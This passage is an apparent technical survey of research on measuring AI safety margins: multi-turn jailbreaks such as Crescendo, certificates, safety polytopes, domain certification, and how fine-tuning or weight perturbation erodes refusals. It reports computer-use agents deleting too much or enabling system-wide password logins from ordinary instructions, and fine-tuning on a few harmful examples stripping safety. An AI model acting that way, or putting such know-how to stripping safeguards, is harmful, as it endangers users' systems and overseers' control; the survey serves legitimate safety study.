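The experiments covered Gemini Pro 1.0, Codex, Llama 2 13B and Falcon 7B, all old models by 2026. Robustness was lower for more complex tasks and for advanced topics such as multi-threading. A failure means that the program written for the reworded description behaves differently from the one written for the original, in tests generated automatically from both. This measures correctness only if the original program was right, because a rewording that leads to a right program after a wrong one also counts as a failure.

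Chance can also shorten the radii, because the search runs each rewording only once. If a model samples its output and produces a different program 5% of the time regardless of wording, the search finds its first failure after 20 rewordings on average. A safety version would use a judge instead of the program comparison and estimate the risk of each rewording from repeated samples. Δ would then be the margin along the prompt axis.

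### Conversations with an adversary

An assistant's reply depends on everything said before it, so an attacker can approach a harmful request over several harmless-looking turns, as in the well-known Crescendo attack. In *Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence*, Liu, Chong and colleagues (2026) set out to bound the probability that an assistant stays safe for k turns. Their certificate assumes a narrowly limited adversary, who at each turn may send any message within distance ε of a reference message. In the main experiments, ε is five character edits.

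Let c be the lowest probability of staying safe for one turn, over all safe conversation states and all permitted messages. The probability of staying safe for k turns is then at least c^k. If c = 0.95, this lower bound is about 0.60 after ten turns and 0.36 after twenty.

Liu, Chong and colleagues try to improve on this in two ways. They first divide conversations into clusters, called modes, by the embedding of the dialogue so far, and bound the safety of staying in a mode separately from the safety of moving between modes. Suppose a 20-turn conversation contains three moves, and the probability of staying safe is at least 0.98 on each turn within a mode and 0.7 on each move. The probability that the whole conversation stays safe is then at least 0.98^17 × 0.7^3, or about 0.24, while using 0.7 for all 20 turns gives a bound of less than 0.001. This improvement requires a limit on how often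 the adversary can force a move.

Their other idea, safety persistence, requires that in every turn, with probability at least β, the conversation stays safe and keeps a stated fraction of its distance from the unsafe region. The guarantee over k turns is then β^k, which they present as an improvement on c^k when β is greater than c. But under their definitions β can never exceed c, because both are worst cases over the same states and messages, and staying safe while keeping the distance cannot be more probable than just staying safe.

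The reported values for Llama 2 7B are nevertheless 0.79 for β and 0.78 for c, which is possible because both are estimates. The procedure draws about 100 random pairs of conversation state and message per mode and measures the share that stay safe, with a confidence interval for sampling error. That share describes an average random edit, but the theorems depend on the worst permitted edit. If one permitted edit in 1,000 breaks the assistant, 100 random edits will miss it about 90% of the time. The theorem on c^k is sound, but the published numbers do not certify safety against an adversary who chooses the edit.

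The bounds are also low. For five turns they range from 0.28 for Vicuna 7B to 0.55 for GPT-4o, so even the highest allows a 45% chance of an unsafe reply. In tests with fixed Crescendo-style scripts, Vicuna 7B stayed safe in 46% of trials and GPT-4o in 78%. Liu, Chong and colleagues point out that the formal guarantee doesn't cover such scripts, because their wording changes by far more than five characters. These results are consistent with the bounds but do not confirm them, and a stronger attack might have produced more unsafe replies.

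### Regions inside the model

Some researchers avoid measuring distance between texts by defining the safe region in the model's internal states. When a language model processes a text, each of its layers produces a vector of numbers, and ordinary geometry applies to vectors. In *Learning Safety Constraints for Large Language Models*, Chen, As and Krause (2025) learn such a region, which they call a safety polytope. A polytope is a shape with flat faces, such as a cube, in any number of dimensions.

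The method takes the internal vector at the last token and passes it through a small trained layer to get a list of features f. The state counts as safe if it satisfies

φ_k · f ≤ ξ_k for every face k.

Training uses texts labelled safe or unsafe and adjusts the polytope's faces so that safe examples satisfy all of the inequalities and unsafe examples violate at least one. The software then checks the model's state before each new token. If the state lies outside the polytope, the software looks for the smallest change that would bring it back inside, although in practice it takes only a few steps towards that solution.

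Chen, As and Krause tested this on three models with up to 8 billion parameters against nine attack methods. They trained the polytope on examples from the three most effective attacks for each model, so the other attacks were a test of whether the region generalised. The steered models kept their scores on a general knowledge test, and attacks succeeded much less often than under most of the other defences. But as a classifier, the polytope sorted only 84% to 91% of test examples correctly, and an ordinary small neural network did better on all three models. The polytope's faces are estimated from labelled data, and a new kind of attack could produce a harmful answer from a state inside the polytope. A state's distance from the nearest face is easy to compute, but it can't be treated as a margin of risk until someone has measured how risk changes with distance.

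Singh, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Enforcing a Strict Safety Margin in LLM Text Generation*, prove a guarantee for an idealised model. They treat the passage of a text through the layers of a transformer, the network design behind most language models, as motion in continuous time. A classifier gives the last token's state a toxicity score, and h is the amount by which this score stays below a limit. Earlier barrier-control methods kept h from falling below zero, which allowed the state to hover just inside the boundary. Singh and colleagues require h to stay above a positive clearance m, using a penalty such as

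V(h) = log(h / (h − m)).

With m = 0.1, the penalty is 0.22 at h = 0.5, 2.4 at h = 0.11 and 4.6 at h = 0.101, and it grows without limit as h approaches m. The controller makes the smallest change to the first token's state that keeps the penalty within the required rate. Given a suitable starting state, h provably never falls below the lower of its starting value and a chosen target.

The clearance allows for error when the safety score is approximate. The mathematics requires a smooth classifier, but many real classifiers are not smooth. If a smooth substitute's score differs from the real classifier's by at most η and the controller keeps a clearance of m on the substitute, the real score has a clearance of at least m − η.

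The proof assumes that changes to the first token can push the last token's state in every direction, everywhere in the operating domain (the set of internal states in which the controller works). Singh and colleagues cite a result that, at any one state, this holds for almost all possible weights. A particular model could still have states where it fails. Similarly, for any fixed number y, almost every number a makes a − y different from zero, but for every a there is some y that makes it zero. The condition therefore must be checked at the model's actual weights over the whole domain. The classifier's score must also respond to movement of the last token.

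Even with that check, the guarantee does not cover a deployed assistant. The idealised model leaves out separate layers, rounding and random token sampling, and Singh and colleagues state that their results concern this model and its score. They illustrate the method in simulations on a small transformer.

### A bound that holds for every prompt

Domain certification limits the probability that an assistant gives a particular off-topic reply. The limit holds whatever the user types, so it doesn't depend on a measure of distance between prompts. VALID, the method in *Shh, Don't Say That! Domain Certification in LLMs* (Emde, Paren and colleagues, 2025), adds a small guide model that is trained only with on-topic text and does not take the prompt as input.

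Let L(y|x) be the main model's probability of writing reply y to prompt x, and G(y) the guide's probability of writing y. The main model proposes a reply of N tokens, and the software accepts it only if

log₂(L(y|x) / G(y)) ≤ kN,

where the operator chooses k. After a rejection the main model tries again, up to T times, and then the assistant declines to answer. An accepted reply must have L(y|x) ≤ 2^(kN) · G(y), so a single attempt returns y with at most that probability. With T attempts, the probability that the whole system returns y is at most

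T · 2^(kN) · G(y).

The prompt x does not appear in this bound, so it holds for every prompt, including those an attacker has optimised for months.

For a 20-token reply with k = 5 and T = 1, the bound is 2^−60, or about 10^−18, if the guide gives the tokens a geometric mean probability of 2^−8. For an on-topic reply of the same length with a mean of 2^−3, the formula gives 2^40, which restricts nothing because a probability cannot exceed 1.

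The certificate makes the system refuse some questions it should answer. In a medical test, Emde and colleagues used Llama 3 8B as the main model and a guide model with 184 million parameters. Without the certificate, the main model scored 73.4% on a benchmark of medical research questions. The score fell to 66.7% when the probability of any single off-topic reply was limited to 10^−5, and to 47.7% when it was limited to 10^−10. At the 10^−5 limit, the system wrongly rejected 15% of on-topic answers when it had one attempt. Allowing more attempts recovers some good answers but raises the bound in proportion to the number of attempts, T.

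The limit applies to each off-topic reply separately. A hundred thousand differently worded replies with a probability of 10^−5 each could together reach a probability of 1, so the certificate does not by itself bound R(s). Because nobody can list every off-topic reply, Emde and colleagues set the limit using a finite sample. The bound is proven for replies in that sample but only assumed to hold for other off-topic replies.

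Staying on topic is also only part of safety. VALID could keep the shop's assistant from explaining tax fraud and still let it give dangerous advice about bookcases, because the guide may assign "No, you don't need to fix it to the wall" about the same probability as the opposite advice. A short reply can also be on topic but wrong for the question. In an example from Emde and colleagues, a tax assistant answers "Once a year" when someone asks how often to shower.

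### Ordinary instructions that led to harm

Computer-use agents, which carry out tasks by operating a computer's programs, can mistakenly delete files or weaken security even when no one is attacking them. In *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms*, Jones, Zhang and colleagues (2026) searched for ordinary-looking instructions that lead such agents to do damage. In one case, the user wanted an account with limited privileges, and the agent turned on password logins for the whole system, which made the machine easier to break into.

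Jones, Zhang and colleagues started from 66 harmless tasks in OSWorld, a benchmark of everyday computer work. A language model suggested plausible accidents for each task and slightly changed instructions that might cause them, which gave 361 starting points. An AI agent then carried out each instruction on a computer. If no harm followed, another model read a report of the attempt and revised the wording, and this was repeated for up to ten rounds. Three language models checked that each instruction remained realistic and did not ask for the harm.

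Claude 4.5 Haiku caused harm for 72.5% of the starting points on operating-system tasks and 60.8% on tasks that spanned several applications. For OpenAI's Operator, the rates were 81.6% and 67.8%. With the stronger Claude 4.5 Opus, the search succeeded for about 86% of a random sample of 120 starting points. Most of the harm was of low or medium severity, but about one in ten starting points led Haiku to cause harm rated high or critical. Vague requests to clean something up, for instance, led agents to delete too much.

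People confirmed 79.5% of the automatic judge's reported successes that they reviewed, but agreement was lower in some groups. In the 30 most severe operating-system cases on Opus 4.5, the judge reported success in 93.3% and people confirmed it in 56.7%. People agreed with the judge on 98% of 50 runs it had rated harmless.

Some of the harm may come from repeated runs rather than changes in wording. For Haiku and Operator, the main results include only tasks whose original instruction caused no harm in five runs, which is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true risk as high as 45%. If an unchanged instruction caused harm 5% of the time, ten runs would have a 40% chance of producing at least one harmful outcome. The percentages also count successful searches, so they are weak evidence of how often everyday instructions cause harm, and an operator cannot compare them with a tolerance α.

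### Random rewording and chosen prompts

Suppose the shop tests 3,000 random rewordings of its customers' questions and finds no failures. At 95% confidence, at most about 0.1% of rewordings drawn in the same way fail. This is useful evidence for customers who aren't trying to break the assistant, but an attacker can search for the remaining 0.1%. For five-character changes to the bookcase question alone, 0.1% would be about 26 trillion prompts.

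An attacker could also use any failing prompt that random testing finds, so the highest risk seen in random tests is a lower limit on the worst case, apart from sampling error. Random tests also indicate how many attempts an attacker would need without feedback. If 0.1% of prompts fail, blind guessing takes 1,000 attempts on average to find one.

Feedback shortens this greatly. In the computer-use study, 69% to 86% of the successes, depending on the configuration, needed at least one revision after the agent had run the starting instruction. If that split held for the 72.5% success rate with Haiku, the starting instructions alone would have caused harm in only 10% to 23% of cases. A language model had written these instructions to make an accident likely, so even they were not random.

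Attackers can also start with prompts that worked on other systems. Jones, Zhang and colleagues took 117 instructions that people had confirmed as harmful on the two Claude models and tried each one three times on each of seven other agents. Between 35% and 54% of the instructions caused harm at least once, depending on the agent. An estimate that assumed blind guessing would have greatly understated the risk to one of these agents from an attacker who had the list.

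For its public website, the shop would therefore have to run a search as well as a random test, and report the search method and the number of attempts. If the search finds nothing, the shop knows that this method failed in that many attempts, but it has no bound on what a better search would find. VALID's bound avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on the prompt, although it covers only the replies in its forbidden sample.

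## Changes to the weights: safe neighbourhoods and fine-tuning

Suppose the furniture shop fine-tunes its assistant on two years of old support conversations. Training moves many of the weights a little, and the shop ends up with a setting that the developer never tested. Unlike prompts, weights have an obvious measure of distance. If θ is the list of original weights and θ′ the list after fine-tuning, the Euclidean distance between them is

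‖θ′ − θ‖ = √(Σ (θ′_i − θ_i)²).

Safe neighbourhoods are hard to measure because a model with seven billion weights can be changed in seven billion independent directions, and a distance that is harmless in one direction may be disastrous in another. The measured width of a neighbourhood therefore depends heavily on how researchers choose the direction.

### The safety basin

Peng, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Safety Landscape*, measured what happens in random directions. They used chat versions of Llama 2, Llama 3, Mistral and Vicuna with 7 or 8 billion parameters. For each model they drew a random direction d from a normal distribution and rescaled it layer by layer:

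d̂_i = (d_i / ‖d_i‖) · ‖θ_i‖ for each layer i.

They then moved the weights to θ + t·d̂ for 20 values of t. Because of the rescaling, t = 0.1 changes every layer by 10% of its own size, so results are comparable between models with large and small weights. They tested the perturbed model at each value of t on the first 80 harmful requests in AdvBench, a standard test set, and plotted the attack success rate against t.

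The rate stayed close to that of the original model for small t, then rose almost in a single step further out. Peng and colleagues named the flat part the safety basin, and they found the same shape when they varied the weights along two random directions at once. The 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 had a wider basin than the 7-billion-parameter one.

They held the sampling fixed with top-p at 0, which is greedy decoding. This hides some changes that matter at higher temperatures. Suppose a shift in the weights raises the probability of an unsafe answer from 5% to 40%, and the model otherwise refuses. Under greedy decoding it still refuses and the plot stays flat, but at temperature 1 it now gives the unsafe answer 40% of the time. The measured basin may therefore be wider than the safe operating region of the same model with sampling turned on.

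The judge was a keyword match, so nonsense also counted as a successful attack. In one direction, Llama 2 produced gibberish at t = −0.5 and t = 0.5, so part of the high plateau outside the basin is broken output. The wall is not an artefact of this, because at t = −0.25 the model fluently began a guide to spreading computer viruses, while at t = 0.25 it still refused. Judging with Llama Guard 2, a trained classifier, also gave basin shapes, as did testing a second set of requests.

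Eighty prompts are enough to show a jump from near 0% to near 100%, but too few to show that the risk is low. If a model refuses all 80, the 95% upper confidence bound on the share of similar requests it would answer is 3.7%.

### A score for the basin

VISAGE, short for "volumetric index for safety alignment guided by explanation", condenses the plot into one number. If S(t) is the attack success rate in percent and S_max = 100, then

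VISAGE = E[S_max − S(t)], with t uniform between −0.5 and 0.5 and S(t) < S_max.

The published scores are averages over three random directions. In a test with eight directions, the average had nearly settled after three.

| Model | VISAGE | Attack success rate of the original model, 520 requests |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 90.4 | 0.38% |
| Llama 2 7B | 85.3 | 0.19% |
| Mistral 7B v0.2 | 82.0 | 1.15% |
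| Vicuna 7B v1.5 | 73.3 or 77.4 | 2.5% |

The paper gives two different scores for Vicuna, but Vicuna ranks last with either one. The ranking depends on the system prompt. Llama 3 has no default system prompt, so it was tested with Llama 2's. With no system prompt, the two Llama models nearly tie, at 81.1 and 80.7, and Mistral drops to 64.9, below Vicuna's 73.6.

Peng and colleagues describe VISAGE as an average depth and suggest width as a separate measure for future work. The score does not give a margin, because models with different margins can score the same. Read literally, the condition S(t) < S_max leaves out every perturbed model that fails completely. A model that never fails up to |t| = 0.1 and always fails beyond it would therefore score 100, and so would one that never fails up to |t| = 0.4. If complete failures counted as zeros, the scores would be 20 and 80. An operator who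 wants a margin needs the smallest |t| at which the failure rate exceeds the tolerance, and should check the worst sampled direction as well as the average.

They proposed the VISAGE score to predict how well a model's safety survives fine-tuning, and tested it by fine-tuning Llama 2 and Vicuna on 10, 50 and 100 harmful examples. On 520 requests, Llama 2's attack success rate rose to 85.2%, 90.2% and 95.4%, and Vicuna's to 89.2%, 94.0% and 96.7%. Llama 2, which had the higher VISAGE score, was slightly safer each time, but two models are too few to show that the score predicts safety after fine-tuning. The differences of one to four points also matter little in practice, because ten examples were enough to take both models far outside any sensible safe region.

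Mixing 100 safe examples with the 100 harmful ones kept the rates at 0.2% for Llama 2 and 1.3% for Vicuna. On a plane through the original Llama 2 and its two fine-tuned versions, the version trained only on harmful examples lay outside the basin, while the version trained on the mixture lay inside it.

### Wider basins and steep cliffs

In *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) extended the method to general knowledge, mathematics and coding. They added normally distributed noise with the same standard deviation to every weight, without rescaling by layer. Each ability had its own basin. In Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, the safety basin was as wide as the one for general knowledge, but in Mistral's 8-billion-parameter model it was much narrower.

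Larger models had wider basins. Qwen 2.5 with 0.5 billion parameters had hardly any flat region, while the 32-billion-parameter version's basin was nearly twice as wide as the 7-billion-parameter version's. This is encouraging for larger models, although the comparison covers only one model family and only random directions.

Peng and colleagues found that ability, unlike safety, declined gradually with perturbation. Chen, Wei and colleagues attribute the difference to scoring. The curve was smooth when they scored the probability that the model gives to the right answer, but had a flat bottom when they scored each generated answer as right or wrong. Turning probabilities into yes-or-no results therefore explains part of the flatness. They argue that it doesn't explain all of it, because the wording of answers often changed within the basin while the final answer stayed correct. Some basins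 are also not perfectly flat. Qwen 2.5 7B's coding score fell from 0.88 without noise to 0.80 at a standard deviation of 0.003 and 0 at 0.006.

Because a few random directions may be unrepresentative, the paper also used a statistical test. For Qwen 2.5 7B on AdvBench, the test showed with 99% confidence that over 90% of random directions left the score exactly unchanged at a noise level of 0.01. This is hard to reconcile with the paper's statement elsewhere that the same model's safety score stayed constant only up to 0.001. In any case, the result allows exceptions, and fine-tuning does not choose its direction at random.

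To find the worst direction, they kept the perturbation's length fixed and adjusted its direction step by step to make the model fail. In that direction, every ability they measured had collapsed at the smallest distance they plotted. Random noise almost never points in such a direction because there are so many others.

Real fine-tuning lay between these extremes. The direction from Qwen 2.5 7B to its official long-context version had a basin much like that of a random direction. Training on Alpaca, a general set of instructions and answers, gave a narrower and steeper basin. Ten training steps on AdvBench taught the model to begin its answers with "Sure, here is", and safety collapsed quickly in that direction while the other abilities survived. Similarly, training on code with hidden security holes gave a much narrower safety basin than training on secure code, but the general-knowledge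 basins were about equally wide. A shop that tests only whether its fine-tuned assistant still answers furniture questions well could miss such a loss of safety.

### A guarantee from the size of the basin

Chen, Wei and colleagues also derive a lower bound on safety after fine-tuning. Let p be the average safety score of the original model when normal noise with standard deviation σ is added to every weight, and let D be the distance that fine-tuning moves the weights. With the same noise added after fine-tuning, the average score is at least

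Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − D/σ),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse.

The bound is the share of noisy models that would remain safe after fine-tuning if the safe and unsafe weights were arranged as unfavourably as possible. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, the worst arrangement has a flat boundary perpendicular to the fine-tuning direction, with all weights beyond it unsafe. The noise has standard deviation σ along that direction, so if a share p of the noisy models is safe before fine-tuning, the boundary is σΦ⁻¹(p) from the original weights. Fine-tuning moves the model a distance D towards the boundary, which reduces the safe share to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − D/σ).

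With p = 0.9, the boundary is 1.28σ away. The guaranteed score is 0.61 after the weights move by σ and 0.24 after they move by 2σ.

The theorem assumes very little about the model. The score must lie between 0 and 1 but need not be continuous, so a yes-or-no judge is allowed. The training data may be harmless or malicious. But the noise must be independent and normal, with the same variance for every weight, and the result applies only to the noisy model, so a shop that deploys its fine-tuned weights without noise gets no guarantee. If the shop adds noise once and keeps the result, that one draw may be worse than the average. The guarantee also covers only the test requests used to calculate p, unless the shop adds an allowance for sampling error.

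The main limitation is that every fine-tuning run the paper lists moves the weights too far for the guarantee to be useful. For Qwen 2.5 7B, the main text gives σ = 0.003 with p at least 0.9, but an appendix gives σ = 0.03. The paper puts the radius of the guaranteed region at 0.01. The shortest run, on AdvBench, moved the weights by 0.071, and training on Alpaca at an ordinary learning rate moved them by 3.14. For the AdvBench run, the formula gives practically zero with σ = 0.003 and about 0.14 with σ = 0.03.

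Chen, Wei and colleagues nevertheless describe common fine-tuning runs as lying within the basin, whose radius they put at about 251. That figure is the total length of the noise, which is 0.003 multiplied by the square root of seven billion. The noise is spread over so many directions that it moves the weights by only about 0.003 along any particular one. The whole length of a fine-tuning run lies in a single direction. So although the Alpaca run is far shorter than the noise in total, it moves the weights about 1,000 times further in its own direction than the noise does.

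A distance below 251 is therefore not evidence that a model is safe. The AdvBench run had the shortest distance on the list, yet it used the kind of training that destroyed safety fastest. Some ordinary models also lie outside the radius, such as DeepSeek's distilled version of Qwen 2.5 Math 7B, at 359.

Widening the basin may still help in practice. The same paper reports an experiment on a small model of 127 million parameters, trained with fresh noise added to its weights at every step. After fine-tuning on Alpaca, the model's error on the kind of text it was originally trained on (the average negative log-probability per token) rose by 0.40, compared with 0.55 for an ordinarily trained model. The experiment measured forgetting in general and did not test refusals.

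The paper also proposes using the damage from random noise as an upper bound on the damage from harmless fine-tuning, since such training is meant to improve the model. Its measurements contradict this when both move the weights equally far. For the ordinarily trained small model, noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 raised the error from 3.05 to 3.13, while fine-tuning on web text raised it to 4.90 and moved the weights only a hundredth as far.

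### A radius from the curvature

Another way to estimate a safe radius is to look at how sharply the training loss bends around the model's weights. Yang, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Robustness for LLM Safety Alignment via Selective Geometry Control*, use this to argue for flatter safety training. Their starting point is preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of responses to favour the safer one. Let L(θ) be the resulting alignment loss and τ the highest loss considered acceptable. For a small change Δ in the weights, the second-order Taylor approximation is

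L(θ + Δ) ≈ L(θ) + g·Δ + ½ ΔᵀHΔ.

Here g is the gradient, the slope of the loss in each direction, and H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives. At a stationary point, where training has fully settled, g is zero. The last term is at most ½ λmax ‖Δ‖², where λmax is the largest eigenvalue of H, meaning the curvature in the direction where the loss bends upwards most. For every change of length δ or less, the loss therefore stays below τ if

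L(θ) + ½ λmax δ² ≤ τ,

which gives

δ ≤ √(2(τ − L) / λmax).

Reducing the curvature to a quarter of its value doubles the radius. For Llama 3 8B, Yang, Tao and colleagues measured a largest curvature of 25.2 before preference training, 15.0 after training with a standard method and 6.2 after training with their own. If τ − L were 0.5 both before training and after training with their method, the radius would grow from 0.20 to 0.40.

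The paper's method, ShaPO, finds the small change to the weights that raises the loss most, then trains the model to do well despite it. It restricts the change to the 1% of neurons that seem most related to safety. On prompts from sources other than the training data, adding ShaPO to the same training lowered the attack success rate from 28.8% to 26.3% by one judge and from 16.9% to 14.1% by another. Combining ShaPO with a method for handling unreliable labels brought far lower rates, but that method alone achieved most of the reduction. The experiments vary the test prompts and the reliability of the labels but don't fine-tune the finished models further, so they don't test the radius.

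The derivation relies on conditions that real models may not meet. If training stops before the slope reaches zero, the slope term stays in the inequality and the radius shrinks to

δ = (√(‖g‖² + 2λmax(τ − L)) − ‖g‖) / λmax.

With a slope of 1, a curvature of 6.2 and τ − L = 0.5, the radius is 0.27 if the calculation includes the slope and 0.40 if it doesn't. The paper includes the slope when it explains the training method but leaves it out of the formula for the radius.

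The approximation also fails when the curvature changes within the radius. Suppose that in one direction the loss rises by 3.125x² + 50x⁴. The curvature at x = 0 is 6.25, so the formula predicts a rise of 0.5 at x = 0.4, but the real rise is 1.78. A proof would need a limit on how quickly the curvature can change. A basin with a flat floor and steep walls is the extreme case, because a curvature near zero at the centre makes the predicted radius very large. The attack success rate in Peng and colleagues' plots had this shape. The alignment loss may be smoother, but using it requires connecting τ to the risk, because a low average preference loss does not guarantee that the share of unsafe responses is below α.

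Finally, the curvature in ShaPO covers only the selected neurons. Ordinary fine-tuning also changes other weights, where the loss could rise faster.

### The narrow safety basin

*AsFT* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) defines the alignment direction as the weights of a safety-trained chat model minus those of its pretrained version. The paper reports that Llama 2 7B stays safe over a long distance along this direction, while a short move in the direction of harmful fine-tuning destroys its safety. It calls this long, thin safe region the narrow safety basin. Because the harmful direction is almost orthogonal to the alignment direction, the paper concludes that orthogonal changes in general are dangerous.

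That seems to contradict the safety basin, because small changes in random directions are safe even though those directions are also almost orthogonal to the alignment direction. In the paper's own comparison, the cosine of the angle to the alignment direction averaged 0.0006 for harmful fine-tuning (89.96°) and 0.0085 for random directions (89.5°). The paper presents the smaller value as evidence that harm lies in the orthogonal directions. But in a space of seven billion dimensions, all except one can be orthogonal to the alignment direction, so we learn almost nothing about a change from knowing that it is orthogonal. The value for random directions is also suspiciously high. A formula that Peng and colleagues cite gives about 0.00001 for a space of that size, so the calculation may have compared smaller blocks of weights.

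Both sets of measurements can be right if harm depends on a few particular directions among the orthogonal ones. Suppose a model becomes unsafe as soon as it moves 0.01 along one harmful direction h. Harmful training that moves straight along h makes the model unsafe at a distance of 0.01. A random move of length r shifts the model only about r/√(7 × 10⁹) along h, so it typically has to be longer than 800 to make the model unsafe. The random direction and h could both be exactly orthogonal to the alignment direction. *AsFT*'s definition of the narrow basin fits this account, because it refers to the measured harmful direction and not to every orthogonal one. A different version of the abstract, on the NeurIPS website, is also more cautious and describes orthogonal perturbations as strongly correlated with harmful updates.

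The model can't stay safe at every distance along the alignment direction either. Moving the chat model's weights backwards by the full length of that direction gives the pretrained model, which lacks the safety training. Between these two versions of Llama 2, Peng and colleagues found that the attack success rate was flat near the chat model and much higher at the pretrained end.

The training method in *AsFT* splits each update ΔW into a part along the alignment direction and an orthogonal part, and penalises the second:

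total loss = task loss + c · ‖orthogonal part of ΔW‖².

If the alignment direction is a single vector, nearly all of the update is orthogonal to it, so the penalty mainly keeps the model close to its starting weights. This could protect safety even if the alignment direction had no special role. Comparing this penalty with an equally strong one on the whole update would show how much the direction contributes.

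The method worked well in the published tests. Yang, Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 7B with LoRA on 1,000 examples, of which up to 20% were harmful. Averaged over five proportions of harmful data, 4.1% of the model's answers to new malicious requests were unsafe with the method, compared with 21.5% after ordinary fine-tuning. Task accuracy was about the same. With 20% harmful data, the figures were 6.0% and 46.8%. With no harmful data, they were 1.6% and 2.4%, so a developer with clean data would have gained little in this test.

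### Fine-tuning on ordinary data

Most operators do not want to train on harmful examples. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) examined how fine-tuning on ordinary data affects safety and how reliably that effect can be measured. They trained Llama 3.2 1B and Mistral 7B v0.3 on Alpaca and Dolly, two general sets of instructions and answers, using 14,624 examples from each with the safety-related ones removed. They repeated every run with five random seeds and saved the weights after each of five epochs, or passes through the data. Including further runs on answers written by the model itself, they produced 150 checkpoints.

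Each checkpoint responded to the 440 harmful requests of SORRY-Bench, which cover 44 kinds of harm. A language model trained on human labels judged whether each response substantially helped with the request. In every combination of model and data, fine-tuning raised the share of requests that the model fulfilled. Training for more epochs raised this share further or left it unchanged. Earlier studies had produced conflicting results on the effect of more epochs, and in one of them safety improved slightly between the first epoch and the fifth.

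Changing only the seed made a considerable difference. The seed determines, for example, the order of the training examples, which few operators would think of as a safety decision. In the most extreme case, Llama after four epochs on Dolly fulfilled between 73% and 82% of the requests, depending on the seed. That is a gap of about 40 of the 440 requests, and the choice of requests can't explain it because every checkpoint received the same ones. The responses were sampled at a temperature of 0.7, so part of the spread is sampling noise. Fraser and colleagues also tested single models five times each, and the results generally varied more for the fine-tuned models than for the originals.

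Raising the temperature from 0 to 0.7 increased the average share of fulfilled requests for all the Llama checkpoints and had no visible effect on Mistral. The ranges for different seeds overlapped so much that a researcher with only one Llama checkpoint could have concluded the opposite.

Each checkpoint is a separate setting, so a safety test of one does not show that the training recipe reliably produces safe models. Suppose the shop retrains its assistant every month and wants to know how often the recipe produces an unsafe model. Even if the test makes no mistakes, passes from five checkpoints trained with different seeds would still be compatible with a failure rate of 45%, as were the five harmless runs in the computer-use study. Lowering that upper bound to 5% would take 59 passes in a row. Testing every checkpoint before using it is usually less work.

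The experiment with self-written answers suggests why fine-tuning on ordinary data makes a model less safe. Llama wrote its own answers to the questions in Alpaca and Dolly and was then fine-tuned on them. Safety fell much less than with the datasets' own answers, and after one epoch on the Dolly questions it improved. The training procedure was the same, so the new content or format of the datasets' answers must account for most of the harm. A shop could therefore have the original model rephrase its old support answers before training on them, though the study did not test this mixture of the shop's content and the model's wording.

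The numbers have two weaknesses. The paper describes both models as instruction-tuned but links to the versions without instruction tuning. If the experiments used those versions, part of the rise may come from the models learning to follow instructions at all. Also, an answer that fulfils a request is not always harmful. One of Llama's answers to a request for hate speech counted as fulfilment although it was essentially harmless, while some of Mistral's were highly toxic. With training, the average toxicity of fulfilled answers rose for Mistral but hardly changed for Llama.

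### Locating the weights that matter for safety

If a small set of weights produced a model's refusals, the shop could freeze them and train the rest. Li and colleagues tested four published methods for finding such a set. The first ranks individual weights by their effect on refusals, and the second ranks neurons, here meaning rows or columns of a weight matrix. The third looks for the important weights within a LoRA update, and the fourth for a run of consecutive layers.

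They applied each method to ten datasets of harmful requests. If S₁ to S₁₀ are the sets of weights it finds, the overlap is the size of what all ten share divided by the size of everything that appears in at least one:

|S₁ ∩ … ∩ S₁₀| / |S₁ ∪ … ∪ S₁₀|.

An overlap of 1 would mean that a method found the same weights every time. For individual weights, the overlap ranged from 0.28 to 0.72, depending on the model, the scoring rule and the cut-off. For neurons, it ranged from 0.48 to 0.62. The LoRA method's overlap was 0.39 and 0.45 on two models and 0.01 on Mistral. Li and colleagues could not reproduce the published results for layers.

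Ten-way overlap is a strict measure. If each search found a random 95% of the true safety weights and nothing else, any two searches would overlap by about 0.90, but all ten would share only about 0.60. The higher scores are compatible with a stable core plus some noise. They are also far above chance, since ten random selections of 1% of the weights would have almost no weights in common.

The lower scores are harder to explain this way, and so is the drop in overlap when Li and colleagues removed the weights that also matter for harmless questions. The overlap fell to between 0.14 and 0.37 for weights and neurons, and below 0.1 for the LoRA method. Much of the stable part apparently consists of weights the model needs to understand any request. The choice of datasets also affected the overlap in a test of the neuron method. Nine of the ten datasets came from the same source, and adding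 the last of these reduced the overlap by only 3.3%. When the researchers instead added the dataset from the other source last, the overlap fell by 23.7%.

This makes freezing a doubtful safeguard for the shop, which can't know whether the weights found with one set of harmful requests also handle others. Li and colleagues report that two studies found freezing preserved safety during fine-tuning, while one found it did not stop fine-tuning attacks. Other weights may take over the function of the frozen ones. A related question applies to ShaPO, which picks its safety-related neurons using a single labelled dataset, although Li and colleagues did not test its selection method.

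### Quantisation and merging

Operators also change weights without training. Quantisation saves memory by storing each weight in fewer bits. Storing a weight in b bits means rounding it to one of 2^b permitted values.

The rounding error can be compared with the steps in Peng and colleagues' plots. If a layer's weights follow a normal distribution and the permitted values are evenly spaced from −3 to 3 standard deviations, the total rounding error is about 0.7% of the layer's size with 8 bits (t = 0.007 in the plots), 12% with 4 bits (t = 0.12) and 58% with 2 bits (t = 0.58). The models were completely broken beyond about t = 0.5, so this simple kind of rounding should be harmless with 8 bits but not with 2. Methods used in practice have smaller errors because they choose the permitted values better.

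The available measurements are consistent with this. Fraser and colleagues cite experiments by Kumar and colleagues (2024) which suggest that 2-bit quantisation makes a model more vulnerable than 4-bit or 8-bit quantisation does. In Kadadekar's tests of small models, changing the number format altered about half of the outputs but hardly changed the safety rates. Nothing normally steers rounding errors towards harm, so although they are not exactly random, the random-direction basin is a better guide to the effects of rounding than to those of fine-tuning. It would be a poor guide if someone had chosen the original weights so that rounding moves the model in a harmful direction.

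Merging combines two models by averaging their weights:

θ_t = (1 − t)·θ_A + t·θ_B, with t between 0 and 1.

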